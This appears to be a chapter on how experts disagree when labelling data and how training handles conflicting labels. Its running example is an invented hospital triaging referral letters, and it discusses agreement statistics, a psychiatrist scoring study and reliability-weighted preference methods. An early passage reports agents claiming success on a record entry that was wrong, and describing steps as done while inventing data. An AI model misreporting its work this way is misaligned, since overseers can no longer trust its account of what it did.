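If two models sort referral letters equally well but only one follows the specialists' steps, the main reasons to prefer that one are that specialists can check its work more easily and take over halfway through. In Wang's study, people who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while people who handed over whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair work they hadn't followed. This second group may also have been less skilled, so the difference may not be due only to how they used AI.

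Steps are also useful evidence when results are slow. A hospital may not learn for weeks whether a letter marked routine was urgent, but it can see today that the model never opened the blood tests. For a software repair, a test can check the result within minutes, so the steps matter much less.

Familiar steps don't guarantee a correct result, however. In one of the tasks that Reintjes and colleagues set, an agent added a new patient to a dental record system, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the wrong insurance number. An organisation therefore has to check the final state of its records separately, and it can't rely on an agent's own account of its steps. Wang and colleagues found that the description of a step often repeated the instruction, such as extracting data from receipts, when the agent had invented the data.

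A model trained to match experts' steps also copies habits it doesn't need. People often reread their instructions during a long task, perhaps because they forget details, and they click through menus where a short program would do the job. Training that rewards agreement with each recorded step penalises a model for finding a better route. Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring only the final state, so any valid route can earn the full reward. Copying can also leave out steps the model needs. Somebody who fills in a spreadsheet by hand sees each entry appear, but a model that fills it in with a program has to open the file afterwards to check the entries.

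It is better to require only the steps that affect the decision or that someone else relies on, and to leave the rest to the model. For the headache letter, the hospital could require the model to look up the blood tests, find out whether the patient has started steroids, and record both answers before it sets a priority. The specialist who takes over needs both answers, but the model can look for them in either order.

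## How far experts disagree and how it is measured

Two specialists can look up the same blood tests, hear the same answer from the practice, and still give the same letter different priorities. An organisation that wants to train a model on their decisions needs to know how often this happens and why, because only some kinds of disagreement are easy to correct.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose two specialists at the invented hospital sort the same 100 letters without seeing each other's answers.

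| | Second specialist: urgent | Second specialist: routine |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist: urgent | 20 | 10 |
| First specialist: routine | 10 | 60 |

Raw agreement is the share of letters that both put in the same category, here 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each specialist marks 30% of the letters urgent. If both handed out their categories at random in those proportions, they would both say "urgent" for 9% of the letters (0.3 × 0.3) and "routine" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two achieve, where *p*<sub>o</sub> is raw agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is chance agreement:

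$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}=0.52$$

With only 100 letters this is a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If the specialists agreed on 40 urgent and 40 routine letters and disagreed on the other 20, with each marking 10 of those urgent, kappa would be 0.60. If they instead agreed on 2 urgent and 78 routine letters, kappa would be 0.05, although raw agreement is 0.80 in both cases. The low figure is justified, because the specialists agreed on only 2 of the 22 letters that either of them marked urgent.

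Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each category is. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply about mental health was desirable. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.42–0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, but only 0.09–0.28 if a fifth were. OpenAI didn't publish the share of undesirable replies.

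In its basic form, kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, which doesn't suit scores, since 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between cases}}{\text{variance between cases}+\text{unwanted variance}}$$

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest calling an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 poor and one above 0.9 excellent. They also warn that a low ICC may only mean the cases hardly differ. If the unwanted variance is 0.5, the ICC is 0.80 for cases with a variance of 2 and 0.33 for cases with a variance of 0.25, even though the experts are equally careful in both.

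Krippendorff's alpha works for categories and for scores, with any number of experts, and when some experts have skipped some cases. It compares the observed disagreement, *D*<sub>o</sub>, with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the answers among the cases and experts, *D*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For the 100 letters, alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha falls below zero when experts disagree more than the shuffled answers would, which can happen just because one expert is stricter than another. If one expert gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is about −1.

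### Three kinds of variation

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation between judgments of the same case into three kinds:

- level noise: some experts are stricter than others overall
- pattern noise: experts differ in how they respond to particular cases, so they rank the cases differently
- occasion noise: the same expert judges the same case differently at different times

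strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates occasion noise with a radiologist who reads one mammogram differently on different days.

Recentring removes level noise. It means subtracting each expert's average from that expert's scores. Suppose three specialists score three draft replies:

| Reply | Specialist A | Specialist B | Specialist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
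| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 |

After recentring, A and B both have scores of +1, 0 and −1, so they differed only in strictness. C's scores become −1, +1 and 0. C has the same average as A but prefers different replies, a difference that subtracting a constant can't remove.

Recentring is only fair if the experts see a similar mix of cases. A specialist who receives the sickest patients should mark more letters urgent than a colleague does. Recentring also would not help with the 100 letters, because both specialists already mark 30 of them urgent but disagree about which 30.

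The ICC has two versions, which treat level noise differently. Suppose the scores in a department have a total variance of 1.00, made up of 0.40 from real differences between cases, 0.20 from level noise, 0.25 from pattern noise and 0.15 from occasion noise. The absolute-agreement version counts all the noise and gives 0.40. The consistency version leaves out level noise and gives 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.50. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends reporting both, because a gap between them reveals systematic differences between the scorers.

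If one specialist scored the same replies twice, the pattern noise would be the same both times, so intra-rater agreement would be (0.40 + 0.25) ÷ 0.80, or 0.81. Separating lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency within each expert requires a second round of scoring.

Organisations tend to underestimate how much their experts disagree. When underwriters at an insurance company independently priced the same five invented customers, their premiums typically differed by 55%. Econlib quotes a finding from the book *Noise* that 828 executives, asked how much similar expert judgments would vary, most often answered 10%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that pattern noise (differences in how experts respond to particular cases) is usually larger than level noise (differences in their average judgments). If so, recentring each expert's judgments would leave most of the disagreement in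 place.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Experts can disagree widely even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score AI replies to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one indirect message about drinking, the user mentions only an "elaborate" after-work routine, bad mornings and looks from his wife. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, giving 360 replies.

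The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they disagreed. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows each psychiatrist's average score, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single psychiatrist, and alpha.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
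| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
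| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every intraclass correlation (ICC) is poor by the usual standards. The ICC for all factors pooled is 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflects differences between the replies.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three scores for a reply lay from their mean. This distance was greatest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for replies about ADHD (0.461). Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects, but also disagreed about the mild ones. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but ADHD had the smallest distance of the ten categories, and choosing an extreme after seeing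 the results makes a difference look more certain than it is.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The results section treats high scores as more harm, and concludes that Psychiatrist C found the replies the most harmful. The rubric's direction is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists had the rubric on screen while they scored, and if high scores meant more harm, they would all have considered harm likely in replies that they also scored about 4 for correctness.

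Psychiatrist C saw the least harm in the replies but gave the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries. B saw the most harm. Recentring C's scores by adding a constant to all of them would correct the empathy scores but make the harm scores even more lenient, so each psychiatrist would need a separate correction for each factor.

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and not try again. C stressed that a reply can suit one cultural community and be wrong for another.

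The interviews best explain the scores for boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

### Whether the psychiatrists disagree on principle

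Jafari and colleagues conclude that psychiatrists disagree because they use "coherent but incompatible" clinical frameworks, so further training or adjudication would only make someone abandon a defensible view. They argue that averaging the scores produces one that reflects no psychiatrist's judgment.

The case is strongest for boundaries. Random error wouldn't explain C giving the same score to 92% of the replies, and C's reason for being strict was that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. But the rubric also contributed to the gap. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the system's role along with advice to see a professional where needed. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Apparently C scored such replies on the missing disclaimer,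 while A scored them on whether they overstepped.

An explicit rule for such replies would probably bring the scores much closer together. The psychiatrists could apply it consistently and still disagree about whether it was a good rule, just as doctors follow hospital policies they would have written differently. Whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI is a policy question that the organisation running it has to answer anyway.

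The gap of 1.69 points between A's and C's average scores for boundaries is enough to push alpha below zero. The ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together. This is evidence against Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of the negative alpha, which is that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

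For the other factors, several simpler explanations remain possible. One is that some experts score more strictly than others. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The researchers report only the absolute-agreement ICC, so it isn't clear how much agreement would improve after recentring, though anyone could calculate this from the data they released. Recentring would help little for boundaries, because C gave nearly every reply the same score and so barely ranked them.

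The replies may also have been too similar. Most of the average scores are close to 4, and C's harm scores are close to 5. With few bad replies in the set, the ICC would be low even if all three psychiatrists could reliably tell a dangerous reply from a safe one. Adding some clearly harmful replies would test this.

The psychiatrists may also have been judging different cases. B remarked that raters have to imagine who will receive the reply and may imagine different people. A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist and B treats adults, so they may well have pictured different users. As with the headache letters, the text leaves out information that would change the answer, but here each expert had to guess it. If this caused the disagreement, stating the user's age and circumstances would reduce it without changing anyone's principles.

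Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so there is no measure of occasion noise, the variation in one person's scores for the same reply at different times. It could be large. When the experts in Lin's study of business proposals rescored proposals after three months, they changed most of those scores, though the sample may have been tiny.

Finally, the study has only three psychiatrists, one for each framework, so C's scores might reflect a cultural orientation that many psychiatrists share, or they might be peculiar to C. The interviews can't settle this, because the psychiatrists, like Lin's experts, explained their scores only after giving them. The study does show that three trained psychiatrists can disagree this much even after a joint session. It also identifies two rival rules for boundaries, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the disagreement is principled.

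### Clinicians who agreed more

Mental health clinicians can agree far more closely on a similar task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six psychologists and therapists assess 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Three of the six judged each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Alpha was 0.77 overall, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists' pooled scores. All three clinicians chose the same category in 75% of the judgments.

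The instructions were more specific. Clinicians filled in a form of 30 items, each tied to one criterion, and the most serious fault they found determined the category. One criterion covered the question that had divided A and C. A chatbot that didn't disclose its AI status, or remind the user of it, fell into the middle category, "suboptimal but low potential for harm".

This suggests that an explicit rule would reduce the dispute over boundaries, but the studies also differ in other ways. All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, which may have given them shared habits. They received feedback after every 30 conversations, and they chose among a few categories, whereas the psychiatrists gave scores from 1 to 5. When the researchers had a language model apply the same form, it matched the clinicians' majority view least often on AI boundaries, in 72% of comparisons, so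 the criterion still left room for interpretation. Researchers could test the rule directly by giving it to the three psychiatrists and having them score the same replies again.

Strict rules can also make the remaining disagreements more extreme. When clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". A single item can decide the category, so two clinicians who agree about nearly everything in a conversation can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

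Agreement varies as much within a profession as between professions. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. The radiologists' 95% agreement on whether a chest X-ray was normal is a poor guide to how often they would agree on the cause of an abnormality. An organisation can't assume that a published figure applies to its own decisions, even if the experts have the same job title.

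### Measuring disagreement in one organisation

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend a noise audit, in which several experts independently judge the same prepared cases. The hospital could have three specialists sort 100 letters, then sort the same letters again a few weeks later in a different order. The interval should be long enough for them to forget their answers but short enough that their standards are unlikely to have changed.

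Suppose specialists repeat 95% of their own earlier decisions but agree with colleagues on only 80%. Most of the disagreement is then stable, and the hospital should check the disputed letters for a difference in strictness, a missing rule or a gap in the information. If the specialists repeat only 80% of their own decisions, their inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement. A meeting to decide who is right would then achieve little, because the same specialists might have taken different sides on another day.

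## What training does with conflicting expert labels

The hospital still has to train the model on letters its specialists disagree about, even when it knows how much they disagree. Suppose ten specialists read the same letter, and seven mark it urgent and three mark it routine. What the model learns depends on how the engineers enter these ten answers into the training data and which loss function they use.

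### What a model learns from a split

If all ten labels go into the training set, the average fine-tuning loss for a model that gives "urgent" a probability of *p* is

$$L(p)=-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

As with the 100 headache letters, the loss is smallest when *p* equals the share of "urgent" labels, here 0.7.

Suppose instead that the specialists score a letter's urgency from 1 to 5, with seven giving it a 5 and three giving it a 1. Models that predict scores usually train to minimize the squared difference between prediction and score, which on average is smallest when the prediction is the mean, here 3.8. No specialist gave a score near 3.8. The model would also learn 3.8 for a letter that eight specialists scored 4 and two scored 3, although those specialists nearly agreed.

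Many organisations take a vote among the experts and train only on the winning label. The loss is then −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label. This loss keeps falling until *p* reaches 1, which pushes the model towards certainty. Training treats a letter that split the specialists seven to three the same as one on which all ten agreed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that preference training usually has the same flaw, because it treats a three-to-two vote like a five-to-nil vote.

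| What engineers enter | Loss | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate labels | Log loss | A probability of 0.7 |
| Ten scores | Squared error | A score of 3.8 |
| The majority label | Log loss | A probability close to 1 |

If the hospital uses the more probable category, the first and third models both mark the letter urgent. Only the first model's output can show that the letter is contested, and it can't show why. The model learns the same 0.7 whether the same three specialists are always more lenient, every specialist would say "routine" on three days out of ten, or three of them telephoned the practice and learned something reassuring.

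Ordinary records rarely have ten labels for one letter, so the model has to learn how specialists split by training on similar letters that different specialists handled. This works only if letters reach specialists more or less at random. If the three lenient specialists handle most of the headache letters, the model learns their standard for headaches.

### Random slips and shared errors

Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage when there are enough examples. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images. With correct labels, it misread 1.01% of the test images. When they changed half of the labels to a random wrong digit, it misread 2.29%, and when they changed 80%, it misread 8.23%.

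This is because random errors are spread across the wrong labels. When half the labels are wrong, 50% of images of a 7 are labeled "7", while each of the other nine digits gets less than 6%. When 80% are wrong, "7" is still the most common label, at 20% compared with about 9% for each other digit. The model learns these proportions, so its most probable answer is still the right one.

The model tolerates fewer labeling errors when there are only two categories, because every error adds to the same wrong answer. If specialists who mean to write "urgent" make a mistake 10% of the time, the model learns to give "urgent" a probability of 0.9. Training on more letters makes that estimate less variable but doesn't bring it closer to 1. The model still sorts the letters correctly, unless the hospital acts only on probabilities above 0.9.

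Shared errors don't average out. If every specialist at the hospital learned to treat jaw pain as a dental problem, each new letter repeats the mistake. Real errors are usually partly shared, since experts make the most mistakes on hard cases and often err in the same direction. The digit experiment spread its errors evenly over all images, so its figures are a best case.

### Majority votes and adjudication

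A majority vote removes some errors before training. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all err on the same letters, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the hospital gains no accuracy by paying for two more opinions.

In adjudication, the experts discuss a disputed case or a further expert rules on it. This can work better than a vote when one expert has noticed something that the others missed. For example, one of three graders may see a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the eye that is an early sign of diabetic eye disease. The two who overlooked it in the photograph would win a vote, but in a discussion the third can point to it. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening* reports that adjudication corrects such errors.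 However, the most senior or most stubborn person may win the discussion without being right.

The number of graders and the way disagreements are settled vary widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging products. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The number was missing for the rest. Some groups settled disagreements by a vote, some by discussion, and some by asking a senior clinician.

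The choice between methods matters only when they produce different labels. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* compared labels for dividing cells set by consensus between pathologists with labels set by a majority vote that included a third pathologist. The two sets differed by 30 cells, or 0.22% of the total, and the models trained on them had F1 scores of 0.790 and 0.791.

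Some organisations save time by adjudicating only the cases where a model disagrees with the existing label. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, two ophthalmologists regraded random samples of eye photographs where the two disagreed, without seeing the label or the model's answer. A senior colleague decided the cases where the ophthalmologists differed. As with Bridgewater's vendor labels, reviewing only disagreements doesn't correct errors that the model and the label share.

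### The Dawid-Skene method

A vote counts every expert equally, even if one is much better than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way to estimate each expert's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each case.
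2. Use those probabilities to estimate the error rates again, along with how common each answer is.

The calculation usually starts from the vote shares and repeats until the figures stop changing. Suppose it has estimated that 30% of letters are truly urgent and has reached the following estimates for three specialists, who disagree about the next letter.

| Specialist | Marks "urgent" when the letter is urgent | Marks "urgent" when it is routine | Answer on this letter |
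|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | Urgent |
| B | 60% | 20% | Routine |
| C | 60% | 30% | Routine |

Write π<sub>t</sub> for the share of cases whose true answer is *t*, and *C*<sub>j</sub>(*y* | *t*) for the probability that expert *j* answers *y* when the truth is *t*. The first step is then

$$P(t\mid y_A,y_B,y_C)=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C_j(y_j\mid t)}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C_j(y_j\mid t')}$$

For "urgent", the product is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432. For "routine", it is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0196. The probability that the letter is urgent is 0.0432 ÷ (0.0432 + 0.0196), or 0.69, even though two of the three experts said routine. A's answer outweighs the other two because A rarely marks a routine letter urgent, while B and C often miss urgent ones.

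In the second step, this letter counts as 0.69 of an urgent letter that A got right and B and C missed, and as 0.31 of a routine letter that A got wrong. Suppose the probabilities of urgency across 100 letters add up to 32, and the letters that A marked urgent account for 28 of those 32. The new estimate of the share of urgent letters that A marks correctly is then 28 ÷ 32, or 88%.

The calculation multiplies the experts' probabilities, which is valid only if their answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. If C copies B, C's answer adds no evidence, and the probability of urgency should be 0.79, not 0.69. The error can be greater over many letters, because B and C agree so often that the method may rate them as accurate and A as inaccurate. So the method, like a vote, can't correct an error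 that most of the experts share.

When samples are small, the usual calculation also often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. If A caught all five urgent letters in a small set, the method could estimate A's miss rate as zero, and a "routine" label from A would then outweigh "urgent" labels from any number of colleagues. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that experts are right 60% of the time, which carries about as much weight as eight earlier cases for each true category.

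Some organisations use a simpler version. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a vote that weights each person by their past agreement with the consensus. A human adjudicator settles ties. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time gradually approaches the maximum weight. This works as long as the consensus is usually right, but someone who correctly disagrees with the majority gradually loses influence.

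### Eleven intensive-care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested how expert disagreement affects trained models. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each labelled the same 60 hourly records from intensive care. Each record contained six values: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, the oxygen in the air the patient breathed, the oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants rated each patient from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

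The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, for each consultant. They then ran all eleven classifiers on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died.

The kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.267 for the patients who died and 0.174 for those who went home or to an ordinary ward, so the classifiers agreed less about who was well enough to leave. Other types of model gave similar results. A patient's rating would therefore depend heavily on which consultant had labelled the training set.

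Sylolypavan and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine the consultants' judgments. They measured how "learnable" each consultant's labels were by training a model on some of the 60 records and testing it on the rest. F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. They compared a majority vote of all eleven consultants with one of only those whose labels scored above 0.7. On the Swiss records, a rating counted as correct if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died.

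| Training labels | F1 on the Swiss records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all eleven | 0.254 |
| Majority vote of those with learnable labels | 0.438 |

The selective vote also beat almost all the individual consultants' models. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should check whether each expert's labels can be learned before it forms a consensus.

That conclusion is weaker than the gap in the table suggests. F1 in this form equals the share of correct answers, so a model that rated every patient A would have scored 0.50 and beaten both. The test counted only the two extreme ratings as correct, but many of the consultants' labels were in between. A vote among eleven people may produce more middle ratings than a vote among a few, which alone would lower its score. In a second test, the researchers averaged predictions over the five hours before discharge or death. When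 they also counted moderate averages as correct, the selective vote was only slightly better, and models trained on more learnable consultants' labels tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.51).

The small sample of 60 records is a further limit, because two models could disagree even if the same consultant had labelled both training sets. One consultant with highly learnable labels rated six patients E, and another rated only one, so their models had very few examples of dying patients to learn from. The average kappa of 0.255 therefore reflects both differences between consultants and the instability of small training sets. Training several models on different samples of one consultant's labels would separate these two effects. The cut-off of 0.7 is also imprecise, because a score of 0.70 on 60 records has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

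Labels may also be easy to learn because the consultant followed a simple rule. A model could easily learn from a consultant who looked only at the dose of noradrenaline, one of the two drugs. A consultant who weighed falling blood pressure differently depending on the drug dose might be a better doctor, but a model would need far more than 60 records to learn that. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that high scores may reflect a simpler way of deciding. They plan to have consultants label some records twice, which would help distinguish complicated rules from inconsistency. If a consultant's labels are hard to learn but the same both times, the consultant probably has a complicated rule.

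### The case for keeping disagreement

All of these methods end with one label per case. The argument against that runs as follows:

1. Some disagreement between experts reflects defensible judgments and not mistakes.
2. Merging the labels removes the information about who disagreed and how much.
3. The people who use the model, or answer for it, could act on that information.
4. An organisation should therefore train on the separate labels and let the model's output show the split.

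The first premise is plausible for some disputes. The psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies applied different rules about disclaimers, and Sylolypavan and colleagues think that some of their consultants' differences may be clinically useful. Neither study shows how much of the disagreement is of this kind. The second premise is true of majority labels. The third depends on the organisation, since a contested letter is worth flagging only if somebody has time to read it.

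There are three main ways to keep the disagreement. The easiest is to train on the distribution of labels, so the target for the disputed letter is 0.7 urgent and 0.3 routine. This needs no extra labelling if the hospital already has several labels per letter, but it doesn't record which expert gave each label.

Another approach is to model each expert separately. Guan and colleagues did this for 31 doctors who had graded photographs for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The researchers trained a shared network with a separate output for each doctor, then learned how much weight to give each output. This needed no extra data, because they used the outputs for doctors who had not graded an image to predict the grades of those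 who had. The weighted version made fewer errors on the test grades than a network trained on the doctors' average opinion, which got 23.83% wrong.

This is good evidence for recording who gave which label. It is weaker evidence for showing disagreement to users, because Guan and colleagues merged the 31 outputs into one grade and tested that grade against a single answer that three specialists had agreed on.

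With separate models, the organisation can also choose a panel and let its members' models vote, which is a third method. Suppose the seven specialists who said "urgent" work in the hospital and the three who said "routine" work in community clinics. A panel with equal numbers from each group would split evenly on the letter, whereas a simple count gives 0.7 for "urgent". Because the organisation chooses the panel's make-up explicitly, others can question it. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest choosing experts by whether their models solve a set of test cases, but warn that the result depends critically on which cases the organisers pick.

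The main objection to keeping disagreement is that a deployed system must often act in one way. A hospital has to decide whether a letter gets an urgent appointment, and a chatbot's reply either includes a reminder that it is an AI or leaves it out. If the model outputs 0.7 for a letter, the hospital needs a cut-off to act on that number. A cut-off of 0.5 amounts to a majority vote, while at 0.2, three specialists out of ten are enough to make a letter urgent. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore settles the dispute, and if nobody thinks about it, the software's default applies.

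The hospital also cannot set the cut-off just by weighing the harm of a missed emergency against that of a wasted appointment, because that calculation needs the probability that the patient has an urgent condition. The model's 0.7 is the share of specialists who would say the patient has one, and they may all be wrong.

The objection is right that somebody has to choose, but it doesn't follow that they should choose before training. The hospital can change a cut-off or a panel in an afternoon, whereas changing a model trained on majority labels means going back to the original records. Storing every specialist's label lets the hospital compute a majority whenever it needs one, but it can't recover the split from the majority alone. Keeping the separate labels is therefore sensible even for an organisation that intends to act on a single standard.

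### Weighting feedback by reliability

Several recent methods apply the idea behind Dawid-Skene to preference training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each person is while the model trains. If the model gives an expert's preferred answer a 20% chance of being better, and the expert is right 90% of the time, the label is probably still correct:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}=0.69$$

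For an expert who is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%. Training moves the model's estimate from 20% towards the calculated value, so the first expert's label raises it much more than the second's. The method raised win rates on an automatic test of chat answers by up to 7.0 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene equations directly, with "tie" as a third possible answer. They discard comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie and give the others more weight when reliable people agree on the answer. In a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, 29% were ties under this method, compared with 12% under a simple vote. The table shows how often models trained on this set won on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests.

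| Training of Llama 3 | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 43.7% |
| Same, without the comparisons people felt least sure about | 45.2% |
| Full method without the agreement weights | 45.4% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

About half of the gain came from dropping comparisons that people felt unsure about. With another model, Qwen2.5, the full method lowered this score from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it helped on a second benchmark. The agreement weights are also mild, since a three-to-two vote still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one if everyone is equally reliable.

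Huang and colleagues also found gains on a dataset that doesn't identify who gave each label. They used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for the labeler. The positions may carry some information, but the result suggests that part of the benefit comes from discarding contested comparisons rather than from knowing which labelers to trust.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) weights each comparison separately, without needing to know who labeled it. A label keeps its full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it. As the contradiction grows, the weight falls, and training can eventually reverse the label. When the researchers flipped 10–30% of the labels at random, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels grew. It was also higher than the win rate from ordinary preference training on the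 original labels, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can do with one label per comparison. Let *d* be the true strength of the preference, defined so that a share 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−d</sup>) of unflipped labels favour the better answer. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the lowest possible error rate in telling which it is comes to

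$$e^*=\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}$$

This is 1% when 99% of unflipped labels favour one answer, but 30% when 70% do, as with the disputed letter, even for a method that knows the true split. Such methods can therefore find accidental errors in clear cases but not in contested ones, where experts most need help.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert a trust value that can be positive, near zero or negative. If the value is negative, training reverses everything the expert says. In a test with four simulated experts, one of them consistently wrong, a simulated robot arm swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, roughly twice the rate of the best competing method.

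In a separate simulation without a robot, the method found the right goal in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one was opposed. With one reliable and three opposed, it found the wrong goal every time. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels makes sense only if everyone has the same goal, because otherwise it could override a legitimate minority view.

### Telling error from different values

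These methods treat experts as unreliable when they disagree with the estimated truth. Cao et al. and Huang et al. explicitly assume that each comparison has one true preference. A psychiatrist who marks down every reply without an AI disclaimer would be rated a poor judge, however good the reason for the rule.

More data can't fix this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R*, for what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so even a complete record of what someone does fits every possible account of what they want.

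Suppose a specialist marks the letter about the headache and jaw pain routine. At least three explanations fit:

- The specialist wanted to catch every emergency and overlooked the jaw pain.
- The specialist noticed it but wanted to save the few urgent appointments for patients at greater risk.
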